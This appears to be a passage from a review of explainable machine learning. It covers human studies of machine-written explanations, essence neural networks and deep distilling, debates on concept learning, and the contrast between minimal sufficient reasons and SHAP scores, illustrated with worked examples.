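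The window fits these results, but the researchers estimated the two-rule limit from people in the same study, so the results for wins in three don't test that limit independently. The lack of a benefit for wins in one is also weak support, because a small effect could easily go undetected in groups of 29. A further trial with students in Bamberg is too small to help, since only nine had middling scores and just two of those learned without explanations.

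### Explanations written by language models

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) tested explanations given in a sequence of steps. According to a summary in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), the explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, which sorts a list by merging shorter sorted lists. In all of this work, people had translated the learned rules into English by hand or written templates for doing so. The 2025 study used language models instead.

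The task was to find a single faulty component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good first test divides the possible faults evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a one-and-seven split gives only 0.54. An inductive logic program called Hopper learned this strategy in five steps and invented a relation at each step. Language models then translated the relevant programs into plain English and made up names for the relations.

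Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, scored these explanations higher than the hand-made templates from the game and merge-sort studies. But when human experts checked the highest-scoring explanations, they found that some made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure.

The trial included 144 people. Forty learned from feedback alone, 62 also received explanations that language models had written and experts had checked, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose the first test in 15 problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in a sorted list. The groups did not differ significantly in any of the three domains.

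Ai and colleagues did find that, among the 56 people who had done better on their first problem, the experts' short explanations raised scores on circuits by about one standard deviation compared with feedback alone. The language models' longer explanations made no detectable difference in this group. This analysis was exploratory, and one problem is a rough measure of ability. If the result holds up, it would support the advice in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) to adapt explanations to what each person already knows.

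### How much depends on the primitives

MIPlain's win-in-two strategy was so short because someone had given the program the concept of a pair. Michie's *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* describes a chess problem in which the choice of primitives has an even clearer effect. The board has a white king, a white rook and a black king, and the program must decide whether the position is illegal. It is illegal if the rook is already attacking the black king, if the kings are next to each other, or if two pieces are on the same square.

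Each example consists of six numbers, giving the column and row of each piece. In the illegal position 7 6 3 7 3 8, the rook is in column 3, row 7 and the black king is in column 3, row 8, so the rook is attacking the king. A decision tree that tests one coordinate at a time has to deal with each column separately. If it also has the difference between the two pieces' columns, it only needs to check whether that difference is zero.

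Trees grown from 700 examples with the six raw numbers were right 67 per cent of the time, no better than always answering "legal". Michie and his colleague Michael Bain then added the differences between all 15 pairs of numbers, and the same tree-growing program classified about 98 per cent of new positions correctly. Because they included every pair, nobody had to guess which comparison would matter, unlike in the example of standing and lying blocks. But some of the differences, such as one piece's column minus another's row, make little sense to a chess player.

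Better primitives made the trees accurate, but the successful trees had 40 to 50 nodes each and were hard to read. Muggleton's CIGOL, an inductive logic program, produced short, clear rules for the same problem, but they were incomplete, and the best of five sets reached 91 per cent. CIGOL had only 100 examples per set, so the comparison is uneven.

People also had difficulty with the raw numbers. After several hours, untrained volunteers had found no meaningful pattern. Jane Mitchell, a professional data analyst, worked out a complete and correct rule in two days using whatever statistical tools she liked.

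Michie also describes a program that classifies trains as eastbound or westbound from facts about their carriages. It starts with 28 properties of a carriage, such as having a peaked roof, and combines them into 1,199 yes/no features, including "a U-shaped carriage in front of one with a peaked roof". Michie thought this number small compared with the more than 50,000 patterns a chess master remembers.

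### Is a composed concept new?

Every concept in these programs is a combination of primitives somebody supplied. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that such a combination is not really a new concept. As *The end of radical concept nativism* reconstructs his case, learning a concept means forming hypotheses and testing them against examples, but a learner can only test a hypothesis it can already express. Metagol could express "mother or father" before it received any examples. On Fodor's view, the examples only led it to select this combination as the right one.

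Fodor later went further, arguing that most everyday concepts, famously including "carburettor", can't be defined in terms of simpler ones and must therefore be innate. By 2008 he had concluded that people can't learn even an obvious combination such as "green or triangular", because anyone who can think of something that way already has the concept.

In their 2025 paper, Joshua Rule and Steven Piantadosi accept that few everyday concepts have neat definitions. But they argue that a concept can have simpler parts that are not themselves concepts, just as a computer file consists of bits rather than smaller files. If they are right, even "dog" is made of simpler computations. However, a trace down to those parts might mean nothing to a person.

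They also think Fodor was wrong to set aside limits on memory. Suppose someone can combine at most five symbols at a time. They can't form a concept that needs six, but if they first learn two groups of three and name each group, the concept takes only two symbols. Similarly, defining "great-grandparent" takes eight rules in terms of mothers and fathers alone but only three with the relation p1, so a learner that could handle only five rules at once would need p1 or a similar shortcut to define it.

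Rule and Piantadosi therefore treat having a concept as a matter of degree. They measure it as $T(c) - R(c)$, where $T(c)$ is all the information needed to specify a concept $c$, and $R(c)$ is the part that must still come from outside. Their example is the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains roughly 587,000 bits of information. An ordinary word processor can display the book, but the user has to type in almost all of that information. If the program had an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters, the user would only have to supply their order, which takes about 57 bits. Both programs can produce exactly the same texts, but the one with the buttons already contains most of the book's information.

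Fodor granted that practical limits affect which concepts a mind can express, but he considered them theoretically uninteresting. So the disagreement is partly about what should count as new. For a learner with limited examples and memory, Rule and Piantadosi's sense of "new" is more useful. Adding Michie's 15 differences raised the accuracy of the trees from 67 to 98 per cent, even though the differences add no information to the six coordinates and a large enough tree could do without them.

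## Neural networks built from pairwise distinctions

Images have too many inputs for Michie's approach of supplying the difference between every pair. A 784-pixel picture of a handwritten digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and hardly any of those comparisons would mean anything to a person. *A neural network model of perception and reasoning* (Blazek and Lin, 2020) introduces essence neural networks (ENNs), which compare groups of examples instead of single inputs. Each unit in the first layer separates one group of similar examples from one other group. Blazek and Lin describe ENNs as "transparent and explainable by construction".

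A differentia neuron is a unit that separates one group of examples from one other group. The name comes from Aristotle, who defined a thing by the class it belongs to and the qualities, or differentiae, that set it apart from the rest of that class. In his classic example, a human is a rational animal.

Some classes have no distinguishing quality that all their members share. In *How Aristotle is Fixing Deep Learning's Flaws*, published in The Gradient, Blazek gives the example of the characters 1, n, 9, H, 3 and q. Nothing about their shapes separates the digits from the letters, so a reader has to recognise each character before classifying it. For the same reason, training an ENN begins by dividing each class into subconcepts, which are clusters of similar examples. The class "seven" might have one subconcept for sevens with a crossbar and another for sevens without.

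### Two fruits and two vegetables

Blazek and Lin illustrate the idea with a network that sorts fruit from vegetables. Suppose such a network receives only the length and redness of an item, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A typical apple has length 2 and redness 8, a banana 8 and 2, a stick of rhubarb 10 and 8, and a potato 2 and 2. The apple and banana are fruits, and the rhubarb and potato are vegetables.

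No single weighted sum can separate these fruits from these vegetables. On a chart, the line from apple to banana crosses the line from potato to rhubarb, so any straight boundary leaves at least one item on the wrong side. But a straight boundary can separate any one fruit from any one vegetable. Two fruits and two vegetables give four such distinctions.

Every unit in the network computes

$$\sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \text{where} \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

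Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of inputs, $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, and a total of zero gives 0.5. An output above 0.5 therefore corresponds to a "yes" on one of the weighted-sum tests in the door example, but it also reflects how far the input is from the boundary.

If each boundary lies halfway between two typical items, the four differentia neurons can have the totals below. The last two columns show the results for a new item with length 4 and redness 8. An output near 1 favours the fruit, and one near 0 favours the vegetable.

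| Distinction | Total | Total for the new item | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or rhubarb | 6 − length | 2 | 0.88 |
| Apple or potato | redness − 5 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Banana or rhubarb | 24 − length − 3 × redness | −4 | 0.02 |
| Banana or potato | length − 5 | −1 | 0.27 |

The next layer has one unit for each subconcept. The apple unit adds the first two outputs and subtracts 1.5, which leaves a total above zero only if both outputs clearly favour the apple. For the new item, the total is 0.88 + 0.95 − 1.5 = 0.33. The other units do the same with their own two distinctions, but the vegetable units use 1 minus each output. The other totals are −1.21 for banana, −0.40 for rhubarb and −0.72 for potato. The last layer combines apple with banana and rhubarb with potato, and classifies the item as a fruit.

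The item is a fruit because it is more like an apple than like rhubarb or a potato. In terms of primitive tests, its length is below 6 and its redness is above 5. On the other two outputs, it is more like rhubarb and a potato than like a banana, but that doesn't make it a vegetable.

### How training builds the network

In the example, a person chose the groups and the boundaries. Blazek and Lin's algorithm finds both from labelled examples, in five steps:

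1. It clusters the examples within each class. The researcher decides how many subconcepts there should be in total.
2. For every pair of subconcepts from different classes, it fits a linear support-vector machine. This is a standard method for finding the straight boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. The weights and constant of that boundary become those of a differentia neuron.
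3. It prunes the differentia neurons. For each subconcept, it removes the ones with the smallest weights and refits the boundary, until the gap narrows too much or too many errors appear. It then deletes any differentia neuron that no subconcept still uses.
4. It fits a new boundary between each subconcept and all the other classes, using the outputs of the remaining differentia neurons as inputs. These boundaries become the subconcept neurons.
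5. It connects the subconcept neurons to one concept neuron for each class.

The clusters determine in advance which boundaries an ENN needs, so the algorithm avoids the search that makes weighted-sum trees so computationally demanding. With 60 subconcepts, six for each digit, there are 1,620 pairs of subconcepts from different digits. Blazek and Lin's network for this problem kept 394 differentia neurons after pruning.

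Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights to reduce the network's errors. In their preprint on ENNs, Blazek and Lin use it to refine the weights of the last layer and to set how sharply the subconcept neurons respond. They don't use it to decide what any differentia neuron distinguishes, which is what matters for the explanation. Blazek's statement in VentureBeat's *How neural networks simulate symbolic reasoning* that ENNs don't use gradient descent is therefore too broad.

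### Accuracy on images

Blazek and Lin compared ENNs with gradient-trained networks of the same size. Their main dataset was MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They also generated images of rectangles, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical, and of shapes that were either convex or not.

Some of the networks are convolutional, meaning they start with small filters that slide across the image and respond to local patterns. To make filters for an ENN, Blazek and Lin clustered small patches of the training images and fitted a boundary between each cluster and all the others.

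| Task | Differentia neurons | Subconcept neurons | ENN error | Gradient-trained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 201 | 56 | 0.22% | 0.02% |
| Convex shapes | 311 | 80 | 6.93% | 7.06% |
| MNIST, no convolution | 394 | 60 | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional network | 127 | 84 | 2.35% | 1.03% |
| MNIST, larger convolutional network | 3,167 | 84 | 0.86% | 0.93% |

Without convolution, the ENN got 273 test digits wrong and the gradient-trained network 162. The smaller convolutional ENN made more than twice as many errors as its counterpart. The larger one made seven fewer errors than its counterpart on 10,000 images, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

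That larger network reached the same accuracy without any pruning, so it kept a differentia neuron for every pair of subconcepts from different digits. It has eight times as many of these neurons as the ENN without convolution, which makes a description of the whole concept much longer. It also took two and a half times as long to train as the gradient-trained version.

The preprint's abstract claims that ENNs don't sacrifice performance, compactness or training time on standard tasks. The abstract of the journal version, *Explainable neural networks that simulate reasoning* (2021), omits that claim but still describes the networks as intrinsically explainable, "even on benchmark computer vision tasks".

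### What 56 stripes can teach

ENNs did much better than ordinary networks when Blazek and Lin trained both on a few simple examples and tested them on harder ones. For these tasks, they multiplied the ENNs' weights by a large number, so every unit's output was 0 or 1, or 0.5 in a tie. They call such a network symbolic. Its units give yes/no answers, like the primitive tests in the door example.

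| Task | Training examples | Differentia neurons | Measure | ENN | Gradient-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 logical functions of two inputs | 64 | 4 | Error | 0% | 0% |
| Orientation: shorter lines | 56 | 784 | Error | 0% | 7.3% |
| Orientation: diagonal lines | 56 | 784 | Error | 0% | 31.7% |
| Orientation: box outlines | 56 | 784 | Error | 0% | 32.8% |
| Routes between ten cities | 90 | 405 | Extra distance compared with a simple rule | 0.00 | 2.04 |
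| Building decision trees | 20 | 180 | Extra depth compared with a standard algorithm | −0.001 | 0.794 |

In the orientation task, each training image is a black square of 28 by 28 pixels with one horizontal or vertical white stripe right across it. There are 28 possible stripes in each direction, so there are 56 training images. The test images contain shorter lines, diagonals and the outlines of boxes, and the network has to decide whether each figure is taller than it is wide. Guessing would give an error of about 50 per cent.

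The size of the ENN helps explain its success. It has 56 subconcept neurons, so each training image is its own subconcept. It also has 784 differentia neurons, one for each pair of a vertical and a horizontal stripe (28 × 28).

One neuron separates a stripe in column 5 from a stripe in row 9. The gap between these two images is widest when the pixels in column 5 have a positive weight and those in row 9 have a negative weight of the same size. The pixel where the stripes cross belongs to both, so its weight is zero. The neuron therefore checks whether column 5 contains more white than row 9. This comparison comes from only two images, but it makes sense for any image, including a diagonal line or a box.

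An ordinary network of the same size could represent the same rule, but gradient descent didn't find it. Blazek and Lin started some gradient-trained networks from the ENN's weights with random noise added. Once the noise exceeded 1 per cent of the average weight, training no longer produced a network that classified all the diagonals correctly. For the box outlines, the limit was 3 per cent. They also tried networks of many sizes but didn't test convolutional networks or other designs on this task, so the result applies only to plain layered networks.

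Whoever chose the training examples deserves part of the credit. A full-length stripe shows the difference between horizontal and vertical with nothing else in the image. The route and decision-tree networks also have as many subconcepts as training examples, so in three of the four symbolic tasks the clustering step grouped no examples together. Blazek and Lin supplied the structure of the problem through examples that each isolated one comparison, whereas Shapiro's chess expert supplied it directly.

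The network for logical functions is the only one of the four that grouped its examples. It has two subconcepts for "true" and two for "false", which gives four distinctions, the same arrangement as the fruit-and-vegetable network. Blazek and Lin could draw it as a circuit of switches. It scored perfectly, but its training data included every possible case, so the score doesn't show that it can generalise.

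### From a network to a route-finding program

The route task is a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The network chooses only the next city, and the researchers run it again after each move. Its input is a marker for the current city and the 45 distances between the ten cities. The researchers set the distances to cities already visited at 10, far more than any real distance on the map, whose sides are one unit long.

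Each training example has only one unvisited city, at distance zero from the current one, and the right answer is to go there. Ten possible current cities and nine possible next ones give 90 examples. Each example becomes a subconcept that stands for one move, such as "from A to B".

The comparisons follow from what differs between pairs of examples:

- The examples for "A to B" and "A to C" differ only in two distances. The boundary between them therefore tests whether B is closer to A than C is. There are ten choices for A and 36 pairs of other cities, which gives 360 neurons.
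- The examples for "A to B" and "B to A" have identical distances and differ only in the current city. The boundary therefore tests whether the marker is on A or on B. There are 45 pairs of cities, which gives 45 neurons.

Together these account for all 405 differentia neurons in the trained network. There were 3,645 pairs of moves to different cities, so the network needed only a ninth of the possible distinctions.

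Each of the 90 subconcept neurons adds up the comparisons that involve its move. The move from A to B gets one point for each of the eight other cities that is farther from A than B is. It gets another point if A is the current city, half a point if neither A nor B is, and no extra points if B is. If A is the current city and B is its nearest neighbour, the score is 9. No move that starts anywhere else can score more than 8.5. Apart from ties, the highest-scoring move is therefore the one from the current city to the nearest unvisited city.

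Blazek and Lin translated this network into pseudocode, a program written for people to read. The 360 distance neurons all do the same thing with different cities, so a single comparison inside three nested loops replaces them:

- For each city A, each other city B and each remaining city C, check whether B is closer to A than C is.

Two conditions cover the 45 neurons that check the current city, and one line adds up the points for each move. A final loop finds the move with the most points. In plain English, the whole program is "go to the nearest city you haven't visited".

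The last loop corresponds to what Blazek and Lin call deliberation, which the network uses when two possible answers have similar probabilities. The program raises or lowers the constants of all the subconcept neurons by the same amount until one answer stands out. It can adjust them together because they all measure similarity on a comparable scale. A complete trace of a decision that needed deliberation has to include the adjusted constants as well as the weights.

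On 5,000 random maps, the ENN's routes were the same length as those of the nearest-neighbour rule. That rule is a well-known heuristic that doesn't always find the shortest route, so the ENN learned a sensible method but didn't solve the travelling salesman problem. The gradient-trained network got every training example right, but its routes on the random maps were 2.04 units longer on average. Blazek and Lin then moved 4,000 of the test maps into the training data, but this improved the gradient-trained network only slightly.

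The decision-tree task had a similar result. The network had to choose which of ten yes/no features a tree should test next. It learned from 20 examples in which one test was enough, then built much deeper trees about as well as CART. CART is a standard algorithm that, like ID3, picks the test that looks best at each split.

### Deep distilling

*Deep Distilling* (Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin, 2021; journal version 2024) introduced an automatic way to turn a symbolic ENN into code. The resulting programs can contain loops, nested conditions and intermediate variables. The researchers say the programs are usually orders of magnitude more compact than the networks.

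The route network can be reduced in this way because many of its units perform the same operation on different inputs, so a loop can replace them. A unit's threshold becomes a condition, and a result that several later units use becomes a named variable. Lin emphasises in *Distilling generalizable rules from data using Essence Neural Networks* that the code comes from the network's weights. Metagol, by contrast, has to search for its rules.

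The conversion is supposed to be lossless, making the code equivalent to the network. This is a stronger guarantee than an imitating decision tree offers. If the conversion is correct, the garage-door problem can't arise, because the code includes every test the network uses on any input.

The code can be equivalent to the network only on inputs the network accepts. The route network accepts exactly ten cities, but a program with loops can accept any number, so whether it works on 1,000 cities has to be tested separately. Blazek and colleagues report that distilled code solves problems orders of magnitude larger than the training examples. Equivalence also doesn't make the network's rule correct, since lossless code would exactly reproduce a bad rule for choosing cities if training had produced one.

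It also matters that the network is symbolic. The ordinary MNIST network has graded outputs, and changing one from 0.6 to 0.7 can change its answer. Forcing each output to 0 or 1 would make the network easier to turn into conditions, but could also change which digit it recognises. The code would then be faithful only to the altered network.

UT Southwestern's *UTSW team's new AI method may lead to 'automated scientists'* (2024) describes two of the tasks. One used cellular automata, grids of cells that change state step by step according to fixed rules. In the simplest kind, each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule set assigns an outcome to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rule sets. After training on 16 of them, deep distilling produced a single algorithm that correctly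 predicted the behaviour of all 256.

A program can cover every rule set if the rule set is part of the input, because it then only needs to identify which of the eight combinations it has and look up the outcome. The achievement is finding this general procedure from a sixteenth of the cases, without someone writing it.

The second task was again to classify orientation. Deep distilling learned from a few perfectly horizontal or vertical lines and then classified harder images, such as zigzags, dotted lines, gradients and patterns with several lines. The correct orientation of some of these images is ambiguous. Blazek and colleagues say that deep distilling finds the exact rules when a problem has known ones, and that on ambiguous or computationally intractable problems it produces rules that resemble existing human-designed algorithms and perform as well or better.

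All of these results come from the group that developed the methods. *Distilling data into code* (Bakarji, 2024) presents deep distilling as a response to the difficulty of interpreting what neural networks learn, but it is a commentary, and Bakarji had reviewed the deep distilling paper for the journal. There is no known independent replication of ENNs or deep distilling, although the code for deep distilling is public, which should make it easier to replicate.

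### Is it explainable by construction?

For the route network, the claim holds up well. Every first-layer unit compares two distances or two markers, the network combines the units by adding up points, and the whole procedure can be described in one sentence. The trace is faithful and short, and anyone who can read a map can understand its tests.

The MNIST network is a much harder case. One of its differentia neurons might separate a slanted seven from a narrow nine, using a weighted sum over 784 pixels as its primitive test. Blazek and Lin display the weights as an image, with positive weights in red and negative ones in blue, and the image resembles the difference between two digits. The corresponding units in the gradient-trained network show little or no recognisable structure. A person can therefore get a reasonable idea of what an ENN unit responds to by looking at its weights.

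Putting that picture into words is much harder. "More like this seven than that nine" describes why the unit exists, but not how it computes its output. A complete description would list 784 weights, and a short one, such as "more ink at the upper left", would leave most of them out. The subconcepts don't have names either, so someone has to look at the average image of each cluster and name it.

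The description of a unit's purpose can also mislead when an image belongs to neither of the unit's two groups. In the fruit example, the unit that tells bananas from potatoes classes the apple as a potato because of its length. Similarly, the unit that tells sevens from nines gives an output for every zero and four, but its training doesn't guarantee that this output means anything. The subconcept neurons can still use it, because they can draw on all the remaining differentia neurons. An explanation such as "the network compared this four with a seven and a nine" might therefore be accurate but make no sense as a reason.

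The length of the trace is another difficulty. The 394 differentia neurons of the plain MNIST network have 308,896 pixel weights between them, exactly as many as the first layer of the gradient-trained network it was compared with. A reader also can't follow a single branch, as in a decision tree, because every unit computes its output for every image. Shapiro's program classified one position after 19 questions, while the ENN makes all 394 distinctions for each digit.

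Blazek and Lin found that each subconcept neuron relied heavily on only a handful of differentia neurons. They hadn't required this, whereas researchers have since trained language models specifically to have few connections. A summary that lists only the strongest distinctions would be short enough to read. But the remaining weights are not zero, and together they could change a close decision. The summary would therefore be an approximation, and someone would have to check how often it leads to the same answer as the network.

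There is some evidence that the subconcept neurons' names describe what they do. Blazek and Lin deleted the neurons one at a time, keeping those with similar outputs together in the sequence. The ENN lost its ability to recognise one digit after another, while the gradient-trained network's accuracy fell haphazardly across the digits. This test could have shown that the names were wrong, for example if deleting the neuron for a certain kind of seven had also stopped the ENN from recognising threes.

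Adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image calculated to make a network misclassify it, offer weaker support. ENNs withstood changes several times larger than those that fooled gradient-trained networks, and the changes that did fool an ENN tended to darken the parts of the image associated with the digit. The network seems to depend on roughly the strokes a person would look at. But robustness and explainability are different properties, and Blazek and Lin judged by eye that the changes were easier to interpret.

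The division into subconcepts is also partly arbitrary, because the researcher sets their number. Blazek and Lin chose settings that made their networks comparable in size to published ones, which gave 60 subconcepts in the plain MNIST network and 84 in the convolutional ones. These numbers do not measure how many ways there are to write the ten digits. A different setting would produce different clusters and therefore different explanations for the same image, each faithful to its own network.

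Even the readable programs can have inaccurate descriptions. Blazek and Lin summarise the orientation program in English as follows. It determines whether each pixel's column or row has more white. It then checks whether the pixels in each row and column favoured the row or the column, and compares the number of rows with the number of columns.

A reader who takes "favoured" to mean a simple majority would classify a vertical stripe as horizontal. In each of the 28 rows, 27 pixels lie in an empty column, so their row has more white than their column. All 28 rows would therefore count, against only one column. The pseudocode contains a correction based on the results of all the comparisons, but the summary leaves it out. A careful reader of the English version would therefore get the simplest images wrong, even though the network classified every image correctly.

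Blazek and Lin report no test of whether people can use these explanations. Muggleton and colleagues' test for logic programs would suit the route and orientation programs well. For the MNIST network, participants could look at the images of the strongest differentia neurons and predict which digit the network would output.

Until such tests exist, "explainable by construction" is best read as a claim about the purpose of each unit. Anyone with access to an ENN can find out which examples a unit was fitted to separate, which isn't possible with most neural networks. How much this helps depends on the inputs. If the inputs are distances between cities, the separating boundary is a comparison that people already use, but if they are pixels, the boundary is a picture. Lin hopes to apply deep distilling to large biological datasets, for example to find out how DNA sequences encode rules of molecular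 interaction, but the symbolic networks in the preprint each learned from at most 90 examples.

### Hu Keyi's logical atoms

Blazek and Lin's method takes whatever inputs a task provides and learns which comparisons to make. *Beyond the Black Box* (Hu, 2025) goes further and proposes building all of cognition from a fixed set of elements. Hu's theory, Weight-Calculatism, starts with indivisible "logical atoms" and two operations, pointing and comparison. *From Molecular to Atomic Cognition*, a forum post on the same theory, describes pointing as the activation of an atom and argues that all logical relations reduce to these two operations. The post presents the atoms as simpler than the "chunks" of knowledge in ACT-R, an established computer model of human thought.

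Decisions depend on a weight, which Hu defines as

$$\text{Weight} = \text{Benefit} \times \text{Probability}$$

For example, suppose staying dry has a benefit of 10 and there is a 30 per cent chance that you will need an umbrella to stay dry. Taking the umbrella then has a weight of 3. If keeping both hands free has a benefit of 2 and leaving the umbrella at home is certain to achieve it, that option has a weight of 2. Since 3 is greater than 2, the system would take the umbrella. Someone who disagreed could trace the decision to the two benefits and the two probabilities. In Hu's design, every value derives from a set of "initial weights" that people can inspect.

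Hu claims that this makes the system radically explainable, able to deal with unfamiliar situations and easier to align with human values, and presents it as a viable route to artificial general intelligence. The evidence is much more modest, consisting of what Hu calls a preliminary code implementation and tests on selected scenarios. Such tests can show that the program runs and that its reasoning is visible in those cases, but not that the same atoms would be enough to recognise a handwritten seven, or that a trace would stay readable after the system had learned from thousands of examples.

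The formula is a familiar way of calculating expected benefit, but it explains a decision only as well as its inputs are understood. If the 30 per cent came from a long chain of earlier comparisons, the reader would have to follow that chain as well. Like Blazek and Lin's pixels, the atoms can be indivisible for the system and still mean nothing to a person.

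## Tree paths, minimal reasons and SHAP scores for the same decision

Even a trace made of familiar tests can include some that didn't matter. Suppose a museum gives free entry to anyone who is a member or under 18. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a member, let $x_2$ be 1 for someone under 18, and let each be 0 otherwise. The rule is "x1 or x2", with an output of 1 for free entry and 0 for paying. A decision tree can apply this rule by testing membership first, which outputs 1 for members, and then testing the age of everyone else.

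A child without a membership has the input (0, 1), and the path through the tree is "not a member, and under 18". The path is faithful because the tree made both tests. But being under 18 is enough for free entry, with or without a membership. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) use the same two-test function to argue that a path is not always a good explanation.

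### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the model's decision whatever the other inputs are. Let $v$ be the input to explain and $\kappa(v)$ the model's decision. A set $S$ of features is sufficient if every input $x$ that has the same values as $v$ for those features leads to the same decision:

$$\bigl(x_i = v_i \ \text{ for every } i \in S\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

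The reason is minimal if dropping any value from it would break this guarantee. For the child, "under 18" is the only minimal reason. An adult who isn't a member has to pay, and the minimal reason contains both values. Researchers also call a minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation or a PI-explanation.

A child with a membership, (1, 1), has two minimal reasons, "a member" and "under 18". The path contains only the first, because the tree stops after checking membership. A minimal reason can therefore include a test the tree never made, because it describes the rule the tree computes rather than the steps it took. An engineer looking for a fault needs the path, while a visitor at the ticket desk would probably prefer a minimal reason.

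Izza and colleagues' algorithm shortens a path by checking its values one at a time. It drops a value if the tree would reach the same decision whatever that value was. In the museum's tree, the only path to "pay" is for adults who aren't members. The child's age alone rules out that path, so the algorithm keeps the age and drops the membership.

This is stricter than the short chess commentary that Bratko suggested to Shapiro, because every sufficient reason for "not won" has to include the finding that White can't safely capture the rook, which the commentary leaves out.

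### How many paths contain unnecessary tests

Checking age first would shorten the child's path, but an adult member's path would then be "not under 18, and a member", where the age test is irrelevant. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that no order of tests avoids this problem. For any rule of the form "x1 or x2 or ... or xm", every correct tree has a path with $m$ tests where one value is a sufficient reason. If the museum had ten grounds for free entry, someone who qualified only under the last one tested would have a path with nine irrelevant "no" answers.

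In their 2020 paper, Izza and colleagues measured how common this is in trees learned from 80 public datasets. They used two learning programs, Interpretable AI (IAI), whose trees they limited to six levels, and ITI, whose trees were usually deeper. They call a path redundant if it contains at least one unnecessary test. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in the IAI trees were redundant, and 46.9 per cent of those in the ITI trees. The share varied widely, as these five datasets show:

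| Dataset | IAI paths | IAI accuracy | IAI redundant | ITI paths | ITI accuracy | ITI redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgame | 25 | 96% | 80% | 34 | 99% | 79% |
| Census income | 42 | 78% | 33% | 255 | 73% | 75% |
| Bank marketing | 57 | 88% | 5% | 734 | 86% | 69% |
| Spam email | 32 | 75% | 37% | 72 | 91% | 76% |
| Letter recognition | 64 | 58% | 1% | 2,429 | 68% | 6% |

The chess dataset is Shapiro's rook endgame, whose features are the results of 36 primitive tests. In both trees, about four-fifths of the paths are redundant, and on those paths about a third of the tests are unnecessary. Shapiro blamed the obscurity of his single trees on arbitrary training examples, but redundant tests may have contributed too.

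On average, the redundant paths covered 20.1 per cent of all possible inputs in the IAI trees and 37.7 per cent in the ITI trees. In the worst tree they covered 98 per cent. Only the worst trees fail to give a succinct explanation for the "vast majority" of cases, although Izza and colleagues draw that conclusion about these trees in general.

The 36 chess tests have billions of possible combinations of results, but almost none of them occur on a board. A sufficient reason has to hold for the impossible combinations too, so it may still include tests that are unnecessary for real positions.

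Some of the largest reductions came in deep trees. In a tree for thyroid disease, Izza and colleagues found a path of 40 tests whose minimal reasons contained only five or six features. ITI can test the same feature several times on one path, which probably explains part of the difference.

### SHAP scores for the same visitor

SHAP only needs a model's outputs, so it can explain the museum's decision without access to the tree. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes LIME, another post-hoc method, as approximating the model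 locally around a single prediction.

If $F$ is the set of all features, the SHAP score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's average output over all inputs that match the explained input on the features in $S$. The square brackets contain the change in this average when feature $i$ must match too. The fraction in front weights these changes so that the score is their average over every order in which the features can be added.

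Suppose half the museum's visitors are members and half are under 18, and the two are independent. The four kinds of visitor are then equally common, and three of them get in free. For the child without a membership, the averages are:

| What is known about the visitor | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/4 |
| Not a member | 1/2 |
| Under 18 | 1 |
| Not a member, and under 18 | 1 |

With two features, each of the two changes has a weight of one half:

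$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12\,(1 - 1) = -\tfrac18$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac38$$

The scores add up to 1/4, which is the child's output of 1 minus the average of 3/4.

The score of −1/8 for membership is the average effect in two situations. If you know nothing else about a visitor, learning that they aren't a member lowers their chance of free entry from 3/4 to 1/2. If you already know that they are under 18, it makes no difference. The score is therefore negative, even though this child would get in free with or without a membership.

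The scores also depend on who the other visitors are. If 90 per cent of them were under 18, the child's scores for the same tree would be −0.025 and 0.075, but the minimal reason would still be "under 18".

SHAP does have an advantage for a child with a membership. Age and membership each score 1/8, which correctly reflects that either one would have been enough. The tree's path contains only the membership, so a reader could easily conclude that the child's age didn't matter.

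### Can the scores mislead?

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. For the child without a membership, age is relevant and membership is irrelevant. They say people usually take a positive or negative SHAP score to mean that the feature can contribute to changing the prediction, and a score of zero to mean that it contributes nothing. On that reading, the score of −1/8 for membership is wrong because membership is irrelevant.

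Marques-Silva and Huang also show that an irrelevant feature can get a higher SHAP score than a relevant one. Earlier criticism was mostly about the approximations in SHAP tools. The tools approximate because an exact score requires an average for every subset of features, and 36 features have about 69 billion subsets. Marques-Silva and Huang's objection applies to the exact scores, so better approximations wouldn't help.

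One reply is that a SHAP score measures a feature's average effect as the other values become known, whereas a minimal reason identifies the values that guarantee this decision. One property of Shapley values, listed in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), is that a feature that never changes the output scores zero. Membership does change the output for adults, so its score of −1/8 is consistent with this property.

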